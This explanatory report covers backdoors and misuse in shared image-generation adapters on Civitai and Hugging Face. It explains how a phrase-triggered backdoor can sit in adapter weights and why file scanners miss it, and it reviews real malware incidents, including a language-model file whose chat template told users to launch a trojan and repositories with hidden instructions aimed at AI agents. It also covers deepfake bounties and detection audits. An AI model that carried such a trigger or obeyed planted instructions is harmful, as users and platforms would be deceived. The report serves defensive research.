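Civitai, which specializes in image generation, had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million monthly visitors by November 2024, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). Uploaders add tags and example pictures to their adapters, and other users see each adapter's download count and likes. Many uploaders also list activation words, but *What Lurks Within?* found that these vary widely in quality. A word missing from an adapter's page is therefore weak evidence of bad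 intent.

*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) covers 9,948 checkpoints and 221,304 adapters that were on Civitai in January 2025, counting textual inversion embeddings as adapters. Every adapter needs a checkpoint to run on, and most of the ten most downloaded checkpoints were descendants of Stable Diffusion v1.5 or SDXL. Users also merge adapters and publish the results, so a backdoor can spread to files whose publishers don't know about it.

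Civitai users train 868,069 LoRAs in a month, according to a figure that Chen and colleagues cite. That is almost four times the number of adapters Wagner and Cetinic found after more than two years of uploads. If both figures are right, people never publish most of the LoRAs they train, so a site that checks only published files has far fewer to examine.

Hugging Face hosts models of all kinds. Each model has a repository that holds its files, their change history and a description called a model card. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) puts the total at over 1.2 million models, including more than 50,000 that generate images from text.

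LoRA is the most common format. Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (2026) reports 7,111 LoRAs in a sample of 10,000 image-generation checkpoints, using "checkpoint" for any model file. Liu and Zhang cite this widely quoted result as more than 70%. The sample came from an unnamed external site, so it doesn't describe Hugging Face's own collection. On Hugging Face itself, the post reports that 20,834 model descriptions mention exactly one method of lightweight fine-tuning, and 20,509 of them (98.4%) mention LoRA, but this count isn't limited to image generators.

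The base models in use may differ from those in the attack experiments. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) examined 63,288 image adapters from a large, unnamed platform. Of those whose base model they could identify, 68.7% were for FLUX, 18.5% for SDXL and its descendants, and 4.0% for Stable Diffusion v1.5. *What Lurks Within?* found that Stable Diffusion v1.5 was the most common base for LoRAs on Civitai in 2025, so the mix varies by site and date. Still, most of the attack and detection results concern a base model that few of the adapters on the unnamed platform use.

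Download counts help users choose a file, but they are only a rough measure of how many people have it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face downloads, used the company's internal records because the public counts are less precise and include duplicates. A 2026 case suggests that people can also inflate the public counts on purpose.

### What the sites check

Many of the checks on Hugging Face look for code that could harm a user's computer. The main concern is pickle, the traditional format for models written in Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the stored objects, and those instructions can call other functions, so loading a malicious file can run any program the attacker chooses. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* guide describes a partial remedy. The site shows which outside functions a pickle file would import, so users can spot suspicious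 ones before loading the file.

The safetensors format avoids the problem because its files contain no instructions for a program to carry out. Each file has a short header, which gives the name, size and position of each matrix, followed by the numbers themselves. Image adapters now usually use this format. Africa and colleagues could read the rank from safetensors files for 91.5% of the adapters in their collection.

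Hugging Face also scans every file for malware each time someone changes a repository, according to its *Malware Scanning* guide. If the scanner flags a file as unsafe, Hugging Face warns visitors and advises the owner to remove it. Outside companies provide further scans. JFrog's scanner looks for malicious behaviour in model files and is designed to limit false alarms, because code inside a model file is often harmless, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* guide to JFrog. Protect AI's tool looks for attacks in pickle files and in Keras, another model format, according to the *Third-party scanner* page on that company. VirusTotal (2025), a service for analysing suspicious files, also works with Hugging Face and is adding support for tools that examine model formats.

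Hugging Face lets uploaders sign their changes with a cryptographic key to help users judge who made a file. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key approved that exact version. This helps against impostors and later tampering, but the person who trained a malicious adapter can also sign it.

The measurement studies also describe how Civitai checks what pictures show. Wagner and Cetinic write that the site rates images on a scale from PG to XXX, using Amazon's image-recognition service, other classifiers and human reviewers. These ratings cover the pictures people post. If an uploader's examples show only the advertised style, they give no evidence of what the adapter draws when a prompt includes the hidden trigger.

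### Why a file without code can hold a backdoor

A small example shows how numbers alone can make an adapter respond to one phrase and not another. Suppose text vectors have only two numbers, and the generator represents "car" as (1, 0) and "cool car" as (1, 1). A rank-1 LoRA multiplies the text vector by a row A to get a single number, then multiplies a column B by that number and adds the result to the layer's output.

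With A = (1, 0), the result is 1 for both phrases, so the adapter changes both pictures in the same way. With A = (0, 1), the result is 0 for "car" and 1 for "cool car", so the adapter changes only the second picture. A rank-2 adapter can contain both rows. One column of B could then produce the advertised sports car, and the other a cat.

The file doesn't need a program that checks the prompt for "cool car", because the matrix multiplication that the generator performs for every prompt activates the trigger. Real text vectors have hundreds of numbers and lie much closer together, which made the actual attack harder than this example. But the harmless and backdoored versions can still have the same format, the same size and equally ordinary values. A virus scanner won't detect anything in either, and safetensors stores both unchanged.

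### Malicious code in model repositories

The best-documented attacks on people who download models involve ordinary malware. In May 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated a tool that OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier as openai/privacy-filter. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and told users to run a script to start the model. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole browser data, Discord data and cryptocurrency wallets. The security company HiddenLayer analysed the attack and found six more repositories with a similar script.

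The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours. The attackers probably inflated these numbers to make the repository look trustworthy, so the download count is not a reliable measure of how many people were harmed. The case still shows that a newcomer can top the list within a day, and the publisher of a backdoored adapter would want the same exposure. Hugging Face has since disabled access to the repository.

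Another case, from later in 2026, came closer to hiding an attack in the model file itself. The security specialist Düzgün examined 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones with 2,428 downloads in total, according to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* ("Downloaded neural networks themselves offer to launch a trojan") on the Russian technology site iXBT. In the campaign he studied most closely, the attackers used GGUF, a format for running language models at home. They added a Windows program after the weights, in a part of the file that software doesn't read when it loads the model.

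They also altered the file's chat template, the text that frames each request to the model, so that every answer began with a command to extract and start the program. Users infected their computers only if they ran the command themselves. Three other repositories contained hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script.

The attackers didn't have to train anything. They left the weights intact, and Düzgün's tool, GGUF Radar, can produce a clean copy of a file with the same weights. The altered template also affected every conversation, so it had no trigger. Düzgün's count of five in 3.27 million covers files with embedded programs or suspicious instructions, and doesn't measure how many image adapters have a backdoor in their weights.

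*Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that JFrog flagged about 100 models on Hugging Face, and about a fifth of them could open a connection that gives an outsider access to the user's computer. JFrog noted that security researchers might have uploaded some of the models as tests. A backdoored image adapter found on a public site could likewise be a researcher's test rather than an attack.

### Misuse in the open

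Most of the documented harm from image adapters comes from files that do what their users want. Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 models made to depict real, identifiable people, most of them on Civitai, with about 15 million downloads since November 2022. Of the 2,000 they examined more closely, 96% depicted women, and many descriptions suggested sexual use, which the sites' rules prohibited. Someone could make such a model with as few as 20 pictures in about 15 minutes. Wagner and Cetinic reached a similar number with a different method, estimating that about 15% of Civitai's adapters imitate particular people.

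Ghosh and colleagues studied what Civitai users request through bounties, in which a user describes a picture or model and offers a reward to whoever makes it. The team collected 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. Of these, 2,984 asked for a LoRA and 1,475 for images.

Ghosh and colleagues classed 48% of the bounties as "not safe for work". A bounty counted if Civitai had rated any of its example pictures R or higher, or if its text asked for explicit content. An R rating can also reflect graphic violence, so the figure may include bounties that weren't sexual. OpenAI's moderation service flagged at least one picture in 1,476 (31%) of the 4,704 bounties that had pictures. Under the researchers' broader definition, the share rose over time and passed half of the weekly bounties by September 2024.

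A language model and a human reviewer identified 323 bounties for pictures of real people, 289 of them women. Civitai banned such bounties in August 2024 and extended its stricter rules to the whole site in May 2025. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in* reports that Civitai's payment processor suspended service around that time over nonconsensual content. Ghosh and colleagues still found such bounties when they wrote their paper.

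Civitai also applied one of its safeguards, a notice about the rules, unevenly. The notice appeared on 86% of bounties classed as safe for work that requested real people, but on 58% of the explicit ones. The 58% figure is based on only 24 bounties.

These requests are not evidence of backdoors, because the requester knows what the adapter is for. But the bounty system leads people to install files that strangers made to order for an average reward of about six dollars. Ghosh and colleagues analysed the requests but didn't examine the delivered adapters.

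### Has anyone published a hidden trigger?

None of the studies and incident reports discussed here documents a public image adapter with a confirmed hidden trigger in its weights. But they weren't designed to find and confirm one, so they provide little evidence that no such adapters exist. Liu and Zhang, for example, assumed that the popular adapters they scanned were harmless.

Africa and colleagues came closest to a survey. They looked for features that an attacker's training would also have, using the training records that some software leaves in the file header. Only 21% of their adapters, 13,224 files, had detailed records.

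| Feature in the training record | Share of 13,224 adapters |
|---|---|
| Rare trigger word | 12.4% |
| Rare trigger word on a minority of the pictures | 1.9% |
| Regularization or prior preservation | 1.6% |
| Training of the text encoder | 49.5% |
| Rare trigger word and regularization | 0.2% (22 adapters) |

Africa and colleagues treat the combination in the last row as the full signature of an openly recorded backdoor and conclude that such backdoors are rare in their sample. But DreamBooth's inventors also recommend a rare word plus prior preservation for legitimate uses, such as generating pictures of someone's dog, so all 22 adapters could be harmless. The signature would also miss a trigger like "cool car", which contains no rare word. And an attacker can delete or falsify the record because, as Africa and colleagues stress, uploaders control this information.

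A proper survey would draw adapters at random, scan their weights, test the suspicious words by generating pictures and publish the outcome. Even a clean result would leave room for many backdoors. If a share π of all adapters has one, the chance of finding none in n thoroughly examined files is

(1 − π)ⁿ

For n = 1,000, this chance is still 5% when π is 0.3%. A survey that found no backdoors in 1,000 adapters would therefore rule out backdoors being common, but it would still be compatible with about 660 backdoored files among the 221,304 on Civitai.

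Confirming a case would be difficult too. An investigator would have to find the trigger, show that the target rarely appears without it, and argue that the maker planned the connection and did not disclose it. An adapter trained on a photographer's pictures might add a watermark whenever a prompt mentions a wedding because the wedding pictures had one. Its weights could look much like those of a deliberate attack.

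### What an attacker would gain

Chen and colleagues call the sharing sites "fertile ground for supply-chain attacks", meaning attacks that reach victims through a supplier they trust. They argue that users choose adapters by preview pictures, titles and ratings, and have no practical way to inspect them. Their case is stronger because training costs little, a fake repository can climb a ranking quickly, and the habit of merging can spread a backdoor without further effort by the attacker.

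What the attacker gains is less clear. A program that steals passwords and wallets can bring in money from a single victim, whereas a backdoored adapter only changes a picture. To profit from a hidden web address, the attacker needs someone to type the trigger, notice the address in the image, copy it by hand and fall for the site. An advertiser would have trouble measuring the effect of hidden logos and would risk a scandal. Political propaganda and sabotage of a company's pictures are more plausible motives because they don't have to make money, but the attacker can't choose who downloads the file.

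Selling secret triggers for forbidden content looks more plausible as a business, but few people needed a hidden version while Civitai openly hosted tens of thousands of models of real people and users paid a few dollars for new ones. Stricter enforcement could change this, because uploaders gain more from an adapter that passes for a landscape style when sites reliably remove openly labelled ones. Buyers would be accomplices, so they would have a strong reason not to report the file.

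Users are another obstacle for an attacker, because those who notice strange pictures can warn others on the adapter's page. Civitai also stores which models and adapters produced a posted picture, so several odd pictures could be traced to one file. How well this works depends on what the trigger makes the model draw. When Wagner and Cetinic gave the ten most popular checkpoints the one-word prompt "woman", they mostly got nude women without any hidden trigger, so a user of such a checkpoint has little reason to blame an adapter for unrequested nudity. A logo on a shirt or a slightly altered political symbol could pass as an accident for even longer, especially since people tend to post the pictures that turned out well.

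The experiments show that the attack is feasible, and attackers could deliver it through the sites. Most criminals have little economic incentive to use it, though the incentive is somewhat stronger for people who want to get banned content past moderators. These incentives would be consistent with backdoored adapters being rare, but nobody has measured how many there are.

### Precautions for users

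Users can protect themselves against malicious code fairly easily. They can choose safetensors over pickle, refuse to run scripts that come with a model, and check that the publisher's full name matches the one on the developer's own site. That check would have exposed the fake OpenAI repository. If they have to try something they don't trust, they can use a separate or virtual machine with no saved passwords and preferably no internet connection.

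Isolation doesn't help against a backdoor in the weights, because the harm is in the picture. Here a user can generate test pictures with and without the adapter, keeping the prompt and the starting noise the same, so that any difference comes from the adapter. The prompts should resemble those the user will really write. If a fraction q of them contains the trigger, the chance of seeing the target at least once in n tests is

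1 − (1 − q · ASR)ⁿ

If the attack success rate is near 100% and one prompt in 100 contains the trigger, 100 test prompts have a 63% chance of revealing it, and 300 have a 95% chance. If only one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, 300 test prompts have a 3% chance. An individual user is also unlikely ever to set off a trigger that rare. A company that generates thousands of pictures can't rely on this and should have someone check each picture before publication.

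Downloading an adapter from its original maker is safer than downloading a copy that someone else has uploaded, and free versions of paid adapters are especially suspect. A user who keeps the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, can check later whether a warning concerns the same version.

### Audits before hosting

A site can do more than its users because it sees every upload. It can use hashes to find exact copies of a file found to be malicious, but merging the file or changing a single weight produces a new hash. Tracing the file into merged models requires a record of which files went into each merge. Such records are incomplete, so *Economies of Open Intelligence* had to collect information on which models derive from which others partly by hand.

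Sites can also scan the weights. At TokenScanner's slower speed of 3.4 seconds per file, one machine would need about nine days to scan as many adapters as Civitai had in January 2025. This estimate leaves out loading time and the need for references for each base model. The many false alarms would be a bigger problem than the scanning time.

Africa and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, propose a scan that looks at the other side of the weight change. In their simplified model, an adapter's update to a layer is

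ΔW = γ w aᵀ

Here a is the cue in the input that activates the update, w is the direction it adds to the output, and γ is its strength. TokenScanner searches for unusual cues. Africa and colleagues extract w, the leading output direction, from each cross-attention layer and train a simple classifier to recognize what an adapter has learned to draw. In this model, changing the trigger from "cool car" to a password changes a but not w. Their method needs no prompts or pictures. This matters for child sexual abuse material, because generating a test picture may itself be a crime.

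The researchers used only harmless substitutes. They trained adapters on synthetic faces and tested whether a classifier could identify the apparent age group (child, youth or adult) from the weights. They also trained 60 adapters to associate the age group only with the trigger phrase "sks person", and included harmless regularization pictures in the training data. They measured the classifier by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member. For adapters trained without a trigger, it reached a perfect 1.00. With the trigger, the average fell to 0.83, with 0.96 for children and 0.68 for youths.

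Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, as the shuffled-label test by Africa and colleagues confirms, although they compare these values with a chance level of 0.33. Against 0.5, the result for children is still strong, but the result for youths is modest. The hidden age was also the main thing these adapters had learned. If an adapter is well trained for its advertised function, its strongest direction may belong to that function instead. In a separate test without a trigger, the scan often detected faces even when they made up only 5 to 10% of the training pictures, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88.

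This kind of audit suits a site whose operators know what content they want to block, since the classifier needs examples of the target or something similar. It would not recognize a target they hadn't anticipated, such as a cat, and it doesn't cover changes to the text encoder. A scan for unusual words covers some of what it misses. Reviewers could run both on new uploads, starting with the adapters gaining downloads fastest, since those could affect the most people.
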